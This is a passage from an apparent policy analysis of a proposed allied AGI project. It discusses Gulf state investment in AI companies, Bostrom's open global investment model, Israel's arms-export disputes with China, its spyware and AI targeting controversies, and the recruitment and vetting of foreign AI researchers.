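MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded in 2024, has the widest holdings. It raised close to $50 billion earlier in 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). The four American companies spend that much in 25 days.

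| Investor | Holdings | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | A paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, xAI | Part of a $65 billion Anthropic round |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joint leader of a $30 billion round in February 2026 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $3 billion |

Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026) reports the gain on Anthropic, and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports the Qatari investment. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), Humain invested in a $20 billion round, and its investment should convert into shares in SpaceX, which has merged with xAI.

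MGX's gain allows a rough estimate of its stake. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. If MGX bought all its shares at February's valuation of $380 billion, it would have paid about $9 billion for a holding now worth about $29 billion, or a little over 2 per cent of the company. The stake would be larger if MGX bought some shares later at a higher price.

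### Bonds, shares and taxes

American technology companies can borrow far more than the Gulf funds have offered them. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same report cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. Goldman Sachs expects them to add $400 billion of debt that year, more than twice that shortfall.

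Selling shares is less dependable. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI sought at least $30 billion, but it cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion after AI shares fell sharply. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that a group of UAE investors joined the round. UAE funds had earlier discussed investing up to $10 billion. If they invested that much, they supplied at least half of the round.

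Even OpenAI has larger backers than foreign state funds. In February, Amazon promised it $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese company SoftBank promised $30 billion each. These companies want OpenAI to succeed partly because it buys what they sell, so they might invest less in a government project that bought from their competitors.

The federal government could cover the American share of $578 billion from taxes. Spread over five years, that is about $116 billion a year, or a little over 2 per cent of federal revenue. If the government borrowed the whole sum at 4.5 per cent, it would owe about $26 billion a year in interest. But Congress would have to approve the money, probably more than once, while companies can spend without its approval.

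The eight other founders would pay only a sixth of the bill, or $167 billion, and the United States would give up sole control in return. This weakens MacAskill's argument that cost-sharing is one reason for the United States to join an international project. He gives that reason more weight if American leaders see AI as just another technology, like electricity. If they instead expected AI to transform the world within a year or two, they would care even less about the savings.

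### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company. A subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of those shares instead. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would now seek investment from the Gulf.

His main reason was that he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He also blamed competition, since rivals were already taking Gulf money and no rule stopped them. He admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

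Amodei wanted narrow, purely financial investments but still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because that would give authoritarian governments control over the technology itself. He recognised that an investor without a vote still has some influence if it might join the next round, because the company wants to keep it happy. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without conditions and refusing anything more.

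With hindsight, Anthropic seems to have needed foreign state money less than Amodei feared. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. On the estimate above, MGX supplied less than a tenth of the total. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Suppliers are more willing to sign such contracts with a customer that has cash. Amodei also had to decide in 2025, before he knew how eager other investors would be.

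### What a state investor gets

Shares do not always carry much voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one class of shares with one vote each and another, held mainly by strategic business partners, with none. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that all the ordinary voting shares together have only 49.9 per cent. A government that bought all of them could therefore still be outvoted on general matters.

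MGX could not take over the company's board. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors, and the founders' votes can decide who fills the other seats. MGX's estimated stake would probably carry between 1 and 2 per cent of the general votes.

Besides votes, investors in private companies can negotiate for regular financial reports, a board seat, or an observer who attends board meetings without voting. In an AI company, these rights matter more than a small vote, because a director might learn what the next model can do, or how the company protects its weights, long before the public does.

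American law is strictest about foreign investments that come with influence over a company or access to its technology. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. In 2018 Congress also let it review minority investments in certain sensitive companies if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to technical information that isn't public, or a part in decisions about the technology. The committee can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it. In 2023 the committee reportedly made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip start-up.

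The committee's own list of trusted countries consists of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other four members of Five Eyes. Investors from these countries can avoid review of minority stakes if they meet certain conditions. Japanese and South Korean funds cannot, although both countries would be founders under Forethought's plan.

A purely financial stake usually escapes this kind of review, whichever country it comes from. The review therefore does little to limit the influence Amodei described, which an investor can have without formal rights. OpenAI signed its November agreements in Abu Dhabi while it was seeking billions from state-backed investors there, and its partners included the state oil company ADNOC, Mubadala and a subsidiary of G42, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *OpenAI与阿联酋签署多项合作协议 深化双方关系*. Even if each agreement is good business, OpenAI would find it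 awkward to refuse a worrying request from an Abu Dhabi ministry while asking the emirate for money.

Foreign state money has probably won more concessions from the US government than from AI companies. The Commerce Department cited promised investments among its reasons for relaxing controls on chip exports to the UAE. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign stakes in American businesses and does not weigh bargains of this kind.

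It would probably have no say over shares in a treaty organisation either, so Forethought's project would need its own limits. In a $1 trillion project, just over $10 billion would buy a state a place on the board of governors. The UAE's funds could easily afford that, since they discussed investing almost as much in a single OpenAI funding round. Selling state funds only non-voting shares would keep their governments off the board.

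### Bostrom's case for foreign shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would go much further in welcoming foreign investors. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide. Rival states could buy shares too, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The company could reserve shares with many more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

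Under Bostrom's model, a state would not need a treaty or a seat to share in the profits, and he expects this to make it somewhat less likely to race or commit sabotage. He also trusts property law more than a new institution, because courts and investors have long experience with it. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, which mixes his judgements with its own, estimates that his model would take months to set up, compared with years for an Intelsat-style project.

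Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score about 0.96 worldwide, while share ownership in general scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This comparison works better for profits than for power. At Anthropic, for example, outsiders can buy most of the economic benefit, but seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the general votes.

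Critics doubt that foreign investors could rely on American promises. One commenter on Bostrom's paper wrote that President Trump had made any US government guarantee worthless. Bostrom answered that foreigners still buy American bonds at fairly ordinary interest rates, and that if they trust American property law more than other American commitments, this supports his model. But a bond only obliges the US government to repay a fixed sum, while Bostrom's shareholders would need it not to interfere with what might be the most powerful company in the world.

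Owning shares in an AI company also gives a state no right to use its technology. Qatar's fund had already invested in Anthropic when Washington cut off foreigners, including Qataris, from the company's newest models in June 2026. A country with such an investment may receive dividends and still fall behind.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for having made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that nobody taxes people for increasing this risk today, that punishing them retroactively might be wrong, and that his model could include higher taxes. He also accepts that a different proposal would suit people who want to stop AI development altogether.

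Bostrom sees one advantage of his proposal over a government project in that both the company and the host government could refuse to release a dangerous AI model. A foreign shareholder with a few per cent of the votes could not block a release, whereas four founders acting together could do so under Forethought's plan. Bostrom's proposal is therefore a good substitute for membership if a state mainly wants a return on its money, as Qatar and Singapore may, but it offers much less to a state that wants to restrain Washington.

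### The Pax Silica Investor Consortium

In March 2026 the State Department announced the Pax Silica Investor Consortium to bring the partners' capital into AI supply chains. The war with Iran had stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks. Helberg used the announcement to warn that ports, cables and shipping corridors were becoming a battlefield, according to The National.

State funds could do more good by financing mines, power lines, undersea cables or chemical plants than by joining another OpenAI funding round. Extra money for a developer mostly goes on bidding for scarce chips, while these projects can increase the supply of something the coalition lacks. They take years to pay back, which suits a state fund better than most private investors, and lending to a copper mine, for example, gives the fund no information about model weights.

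The consortium would still need ownership rules. A state fund with a controlling stake in a port or power grid could become the kind of problem Helberg warned about in January if its government changed sides. Loans and minority stakes would avoid most of that danger. The UAE and Qatar may ask for chips or a larger role in return for their money, and Washington should negotiate those requests separately, because it can find the money elsewhere.

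## Israel, its AI talent and its past arms sales to China

Israel's main contribution to an AI coalition would be its engineers, many of whom already work for American companies. Israel is a close military partner of the United States, but the United States had to press it to cancel arms deals with China in 2000 and again in 2005. Israel then rewrote its export law. Its spyware sales and its army's reported use of AI in Gaza are a separate problem, because they could make other states less willing to accept a coalition that included Israel.

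### How much AI talent Israel has

Israel has the densest AI workforce in the world by one loose measure, but not by a stricter one. Stanford HAI reports that 2.1 per cent of Israeli LinkedIn members qualified as AI talent in 2025, ahead of Singapore at 1.8 per cent. Its stricter count, which excludes China, covers people who have produced AI research, data or models. By that count, Israel has 52 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States and 110 in Switzerland. The Israeli total is about 5,190, so even if all of them joined the project, they would add little more than 2 per cent to the American pool.

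The specialities of Israel's AI workers matter more than their number. Slow connections between chips leave expensive processors idle during training. Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli company that makes fast connections, for $6.9 billion, and now manages its whole communications-chip division from Israel. According to Globes' *Nvidia CEO’s plight sends nervous shock waves across Israel*, the operations run from Israel brought in $17.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Israeli teams have also worked on Intel's Gaudi AI processors and Amazon's Graviton chips, The Jerusalem Post reports.

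Israel is also strong in cybersecurity. Veterans of Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, have founded many security companies, and Google agreed to pay $32 billion for one Israeli firm, Wiz. People with this experience would be useful to an AI project that had to protect its model weights from Chinese hackers.

Israel would not contribute frontier models to the coalition. A draft national strategy, the Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), predicts that the United States will keep leading in large models and advises Israel not to compete, since it could not win. Israel also scores poorly on energy and on sites for large data centres, according to Ynet's *Israel has the world’s densest AI talent pool*. Nvidia has nonetheless committed more than 200,000 of its processors to data centres in Israel by 2030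 (Business Standard's *Nvidia announces massive build-out of AI infrastructure in Israel*), compared with about 4,000 in the country's national supercomputer.

### What American companies already employ

More than 400 multinational research centres operate in Israel. The Israeli business site CTech estimates that multinationals employ about a third of the country's high-tech workers, which would be roughly 130,000 people. Nvidia has about 6,000 staff there and is planning a campus for 10,000. Intel had 9,300 in 2025.

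The United States therefore gets most of what Israel has to offer through ordinary jobs. Some of the work is also moving abroad. CTech reports that the share of private Israeli technology companies' staff working in Israel fell from 69 per cent in January 2019 to 62 per cent in March 2026. Most of the growth in foreign staff was in the United States.

Israel has some leverage over Nvidia. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, it left the firm's intellectual property in Israel, so the Israeli government could in principle restrict its export. Globes reports that many people believe Nvidia's presence protects Israel from severe economic sanctions, because they would hurt Nvidia too. But Nvidia's Israeli laboratories design chips and do not manufacture them. If the laboratories closed, factories in Taiwan could keep making the current generation, and the closure would disrupt the next one. An Israeli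 cutoff would therefore take much longer to do damage than one by Taiwan or South Korea.

### The Phalcon radar

American suspicion of Israel's dealings with China goes back at least to the Lavi, a fighter Israel developed with American money and technology and cancelled in 1987. US naval intelligence wrote in the 1990s that Israel had helped China design the J-10, which first flew in 1998. Israel denies passing on American technology from the Lavi, and the J-10's Chinese designers say it is their own work. The two aircraft have a similar layout, with small wings near the nose and a triangular main wing, but so do several European fighters. Some Israeli help seems likely, but no public evidence establishes how much of it came from the Lavi.

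Israel was also accused of giving China technology from the Patriot missile. An American team went to Israel in 1992 to check these reports and found no evidence for them.

The Phalcon case is much clearer, because Israel never denied the sale. In the 1990s it agreed to supply China with the Phalcon, an early-warning radar mounted on a large aircraft. The radar had a range of up to 250 miles, and China had nothing like it. American commanders worried about facing it in a war over Taiwan.

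Washington could not simply forbid Israel's planned sale of the Phalcon radar to China. In November 1999 a State Department spokesman said there was "no reason to believe" that the radar contained technology under American control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal* (1999). The Clinton administration had to persuade Israel instead, and Prime Minister Ehud Barak at first refused. The Arms Control Association's *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal* reports that he changed his mind under American pressure. Defence Secretary William Cohen objected forcefully on a visit in April 2000, and three days later five senators, including the Republican majority leader, wrote to Barak and hinted that he was risking a multibillion-dollar aid package.

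Barak cancelled the sale that July. Israel later paid China compensation, reportedly about $350 million. It then sold the same radar to India with American approval, so Washington had objected to China as the buyer.

### The Harpy drones and the F-35

In January 2003, American and Israeli officials said Israel had promised not to export anything that could harm US security (Arms Control Association's *Israeli Arms Exports to China of Growing Concern to U.S* (2003)), but less than two years later the two governments were in a worse dispute.

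In the 1990s, Israel sold China as many as 100 Harpy drones, which circle over an area and dive into any hostile radar that switches on. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*, the sale became public in July 2002, when the Washington Times reported that the drones had appeared in a Chinese exercise opposite Taiwan. In 2004 a US congressional commission warned that the Harpy threatened Taiwan's command centres and American forces. Israel's defence ministry said the commission had its facts wrong, and sources at the Israeli embassy said Israel's export controls were among the best in the world.

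By then some of the drones were due for work in Israel. Israel said it was only refurbishing old equipment it had exported with American consent. American officials said it was upgrading the drones with technology the United States had shared, and accused Israel of misleading them. FlightGlobal reported both accounts, and neither government published enough to show which was correct.

The Bush administration objected to Israel's Harpy contract with China in December 2004 and then imposed sanctions. It suspended cooperation with the Israeli air force on the F-35 and other high-tech projects, and demanded details of more than 60 Israeli security deals with China, according to Space Daily's *US Demands Answers From Israel Over China Arms Sales* (2005). The Pentagon also refused to deal with senior officials at Israel's defence ministry. Israel cancelled the contract in June 2005, according to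 the Mail & Guardian's *Israel scraps arms deal with China* (2005).

That summer the two governments agreed on terms for ending the sanctions. Defense Industry Daily's *Follow-Up* lists three Israeli commitments: to consult Washington on arms sales, to follow the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement (one of the four multilateral export-control groups) and to set up a proper export-control system. Washington restored Israel's access to technology in stages, and Israel received its first F-35s in 2016.

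### The law of 2007 and the record since

Israel's parliament passed the Defense Export Control Law in 2007. A company now needs one licence to market military goods or know-how abroad and another to export them. A dedicated agency in the defence ministry issues the licences and consults the foreign ministry. Violators can go to prison.

The law would probably not have stopped the Phalcon or Harpy sales, because the government approved them and a state-owned company made both systems. The promise to consult Washington addresses the risk of government-approved sales more directly. *Between Beijing and Washington*, a journal article on Israel's technology transfers, describes defence relations with China as severed after 2005, while civilian technology ties continued.

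No comparable dispute over a government-approved arms sale to China has come to light since, but two smaller cases have. In 2013 the head of the export-control agency resigned after the United States complained that an Israeli cooling system with uses in missiles had reached China. In 2021 Israel's security service said it had investigated more than 20 people for illegally making and selling armed drones to an Asian country, which Israeli press reports identified as China. Prosecutors then moved to charge some of them.

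Chinese investment has been harder to control. In 2015 Israel gave Shanghai International Port Group, a company under Shanghai's city government, a 25-year contract to run a new container terminal in Haifa, where American warships sometimes dock. American officials feared that the operator could spy on the ships, but Israel went ahead, and the terminal opened in 2021. Helberg's worry about who controls a partner's biggest port therefore applies quite well to Israel, a founding member of his coalition.

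Under American pressure, Israel set up a committee in 2019 to advise on foreign investments. It covered industries such as energy, transport and telecommunications, in which investors already needed a regulator's approval, and left out most technology companies. That omission matters for an AI coalition because a Chinese investor could learn more about AI technology from a chip start-up than from a container terminal.

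### Pegasus

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, the spyware used against the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor. Pegasus can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone, often without the owner clicking on anything. NSO says it sells only to governments, for fighting crime and terrorism. Researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in many countries.

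Israel's defence ministry licensed each of these NSO sales, as the 2007 law required. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used such export licences to win diplomatic favours, including from Arab states with which it was improving relations. NSO's customers also included democracies. Germany's federal police bought a version of Pegasus, and the FBI bought a licence to test it.

The US Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO in November 2021, saying the company's tools had enabled foreign governments to target dissidents. Israel then reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37. This was another correction under American pressure, but the ministry could add countries to the list again without telling anyone.

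Advanced AI models that are good at finding flaws in software could make surveillance tools like Pegasus cheaper and more common. The coalition could require members to get its consent before they export surveillance tools built with its models. Without such a rule, Israel could comply with its own law while selling the project's capabilities to governments the coalition had refused to admit.

### AI targeting in Gaza

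In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to pick people to kill in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds checking each name, even though they knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases. They also said the army had accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

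The army rejected this account and said it did not use AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently under international law. Outsiders have not been able to examine the system or the records of the strikes. The officers' accounts agree in some detail, but the officers are anonymous, and the army has an obvious interest in denying what they said.

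American companies have supplied some of the Israeli military's computing. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain cloud and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said its review had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. According to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. A coalition member with its own copy of a model's weights could keep using the model after a supplier cut off its services.

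Amodei's condition that members reject AI-powered repression is hard to apply to Israel. The safeguards he recommends for the United States protect a government's own public. The coalition would have to decide whether such safeguards should also protect Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, who live under Israeli surveillance but cannot vote in Israeli elections.

Israel's entry would also be awkward for other members. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. Israel denies the allegations and the court's jurisdiction. All of Forethought's proposed founders except the United States belong to the court, so the warrant obliged each of them to arrest him if he visited. Their governments would struggle to defend giving him a say over the world's most powerful AI.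 The coalition would probably also lose even more support in Muslim-majority countries.

### Israel's place in Pax Silica

Israel has been much easier to include in Pax Silica, a coalition with lower stakes. Israel was a founder, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside Qatar, whose capital it had bombed fourteen months earlier in an attempt to kill Hamas leaders. Helberg said in an interview that "shared supply chains are actually more powerful than shared ideology" (Azriel, 2026, *Washington and Jerusalem sign landmark AI and critical technologies pact*).

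The pact in that headline is a joint statement from January 2026 (Jewish Virtual Library, *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel*, 2026). In it, the two governments launch a partnership on AI, chips, robotics, space and energy, and promise to work more closely on protecting sensitive research. An existing economic forum will steer the partnership. The statement creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to any spending.

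It is also unclear how much access to American technology Israel has gained. CTech's *From yellow list to gold club* reported that Israel had won unrestricted access to the AI supply chain. The Innovation Authority's strategy, published three months later, still listed "Tier 1" status under American chip rules as a target for the next five years, although Washington had already abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which created the tiers.

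In June the Israeli cabinet approved a national AI programme that Netanyahu said would make the country "an AI superpower". *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, urges the United States to respond with deeper cooperation. Joint research would not require giving Israel a vote in an AGI project or a share of the project's model weights.

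### Whether a corrected leak counts against a candidate

Israel deserves some credit for how it resolved the disputes of 2000 and 2005. When it had to choose between China's business and American technology, it gave up the business, paid compensation and changed its law. Turkey faced a similar choice, kept its Russian air-defence system and lost its place in the F-35 programme. A candidate with a clean record may have better controls than Israel, or it may never have faced such a choice.

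Both times, however, Israel backed down only when it stood to lose something large, and the promise of January 2003 did little on its own. Outsiders also raised the alarm in both cases, whereas TSMC detected and reported its own leak. The drone case of 2021 is more encouraging because Israel's own security service exposed it.

American pressure worked because the United States could suspend what it was giving Israel. A founder's seat in the coalition would be hard to take away, which would weaken that threat. Washington also had months to argue over the Phalcon before Israel was due to deliver it, but it would have no such time if model weights leaked.

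Israel's past spying on the United States is another reason not to give it the weights. In 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who had been selling secrets to Israel. Israel called it a rogue operation and did not admit until 1998 that he had been its agent. The two countries have shared a great deal of intelligence since then, so the case did not make Israel untrustworthy for every purpose.

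Israel's reforms are a good reason to give it roles that the coalition can suspend, such as joint research, chip design and help securing data centres. If Israel takes on chip design and research, the coalition should ask it to screen foreign investment in AI and chip companies as well as in ports. Refusing Israel a founding seat would carry little risk, because it depends on American weapons, could hardly turn to Beijing, and would still have engineers working for Nvidia.

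## Recruiting foreign researchers without admitting their home states

Many of the researchers who build American AI grew up in countries that are unlikely ever to join an allied project. Companies hire them individually, and their governments get no votes or model weights. An AGI project could recruit the same way, but if it classified its work, American law would keep most non-citizens out.

### Where leading AI researchers come from

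The best-known counts of AI talent sample researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI research conference. They use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they grew up. The think tank MacroPolo did this for the 2019 conference, with a sample of 675 researchers, and again for 2022. MacroPolo has since closed, but The Economist applied its method to 600 random papers from 2025, by almost 4,000 researchers.

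The table combines these results with figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) and from KrASIA. The last column covers only researchers working in the United States.

| Conference | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US | US-based, with first degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 59% | 27% |
| 2022 | Nearly half | 28% | 42% | 38% |
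| 2025 | About half | 37% | 32% | 35% |

In 2025 as many of the US-based researchers had a first degree from China as from the United States. The figures probably overstate China's share of the people who could build a frontier model, because Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while American companies keep much of their best work secret. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree, although that list includes marketing and design staff.

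The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

The disputed candidates employ far fewer of these researchers than China or the United States. In The Economist's counts for 2025, South Korea had 4.2 per cent of them, Israel 1.3 per cent and India 0.5 per cent. The counts do not list Taiwan. These shares are approximate. The counts add up to more than the number of researchers in the sample, so some people probably appear more than once.

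They also leave out emigrants, who matter most in India's case. In 2019, 11 per cent of the US-based researchers had a first degree from India, as many as from the whole of Europe. India's share of top researchers had slipped by 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, but the United States has attracted many Indian researchers without offering India anything in return. South Korea's researchers are harder to recruit this way because many work in their own country.

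Researchers who settle in the United States usually stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions, and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 and ten had gone to Chinese ones. But losing even a few can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes some of the best openly available models.

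The supply of newcomers looks less secure. The share of the authors with Chinese first degrees who were working in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 per cent in 2025. Among those who had also earned a graduate degree abroad, it rose from 12 to 28 per cent.

### Visas and the $100,000 fee

Most foreign graduates who work for American technology companies start on an H-1B, a temporary visa that an employer has to request. The government issues roughly 85,000 a year under a cap. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a one-time fee of $100,000 on new requests for people outside the country.

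Courts have disagreed about whether Trump could impose the $100,000 fee on H-1B visas. A judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as a tax that the president had no power to impose. An appeals court then refused to restore it while the government appealed, as National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains. Trump still extended the fee in September for another year. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* predicts that the government will claim the ruling does not cover the new proclamation.

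An AGI project could easily afford the fee. Recruiting a thousand researchers would cost it $100 million in fees, or 0.01 per cent of a $1 trillion budget. Leading researchers can also apply for the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap and no such fee.

The universities and small companies that train future recruits would find it harder to raise the money for the $100,000 H-1B fee. A further proposal would apply a $103,265 fee to people already in the United States, including foreign students looking for their first job, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. Non-citizens make up nearly half of the people who earn AI-relevant doctorates at American universities, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

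### When sharing know-how counts as an export

Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country of nationality, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not cover published research or employees who are U.S. permanent residents.

A company that needs a licence has to apply separately for each employee and include a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The employee cannot work with the controlled technology until the licence is granted. Nationals of partner countries can see some controlled technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. A recruit's prospects therefore depend partly on relations between governments.

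The rule's scope at an AI company is often unclear. The Commerce Department dropped its controls on model weights in November 2026, but a model can produce controlled information on demand, for example when staff test whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon. Just Security suggests keeping records of employees' prompts to unreleased models and the models' outputs.

In June 2026 the department went much further. Its order to cut off foreigners from Anthropic's newest models covered the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that applying the same rule to every developer might make it illegal to build frontier models, because so many of the people who build them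 are foreigners.

### Security clearances

A classified project would be much harder for foreigners to join. The US government gives full security clearances only to its own citizens. A non-citizen with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but not to top-secret material. Green card holders normally wait five years to become citizens, and annual limits per country mean that Indian and Chinese applicants often wait years for the card itself.

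Membership in the coalition would help a state's researchers most when they need clearance for classified work. Under security agreements, the United States can accept the clearances an allied government grants its own citizens, as it does in parts of AUKUS. A South Korean physicist could then join a classified project without becoming a US citizen, while an Indian physicist could not unless India had a similar agreement.

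Even Americans often wait more than six months for a top-secret clearance. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that the government's hiring and clearance procedures could not bring in outside AI experts fast enough in a national security crisis. One of the more promising hiring routes excludes employees of for-profit companies, who have much of the expertise.

The project could avoid most of these delays by leaving ordinary research unclassified. Just Security proposes that companies vet staff according to what they can access. Most would need only a basic check. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face closer scrutiny of their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy the weights would face the most thorough investigation. The project could then hire widely while trusting only a small group with the weights.

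### Refugees, the British team and Klaus Fuchs

The Manhattan Project hired refugees individually and took in a British team under the Quebec Agreement. Many of the refugees came from countries the United States was about to fight. Enrico Fermi left Italy in 1938, when new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. American law classed him as an enemy alien until October 1942, and he was still an Italian citizen that December, when his team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. Hans Bethe, who had lost his university post in Germany because his mother came from a Jewish family, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

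The US Army could easily have turned away some of the foreign scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project. A 1940 intelligence report advised against employing Fermi or the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard on secret work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later tried to have Szilard interned, but the secretary of war refused. Fermi and Szilard designed the Chicago reactor together.

The British team began arriving in late 1943, and about two dozen of its scientists went to Los Alamos. Some were refugees too. Britain made the Austrian physicist Otto Frisch a citizen within days so he could go. Groves relied on the British government's assurance that it had vetted the whole team.

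The team included Klaus Fuchs, who had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. Britain's security service had a report that he was a communist, but discounted it because it came from the Nazi authorities. Fuchs started work on the British bomb project in 1941 and became a British citizen in 1942. He had been spying for the Soviet Union for about two years when he reached the United States. At Los Alamos he worked in Bethe's division and gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, after decrypted Soviet messages pointed to him.

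When the Manhattan Project admitted Britain, it relied on British vetting. If the United States had recruited Klaus Fuchs directly, its own officers would have checked him, though they might well have missed him too. They cleared Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, where Fuchs also worked. An AGI project that admits several states should keep the right to vet anyone who can access the weights, whichever government has already cleared them.

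Recruits can also take knowledge home to a state that was never admitted. France had no part in the Quebec Agreement, but French scientists worked at the allied nuclear laboratory in Montreal. In July 1944 three of them told General de Gaulle about the bomb when he visited Ottawa. One of the three, Bertrand Goldschmidt, later helped build France's nuclear programme.

### The theft of Google's AI secrets

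Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, is the best recent example of insider theft. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, he founded a company in China and told investors he could copy Google's technology. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google identity card to make it look as if he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

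In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). But in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

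The theft convictions stood, and Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year. That exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He is appealing. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him.

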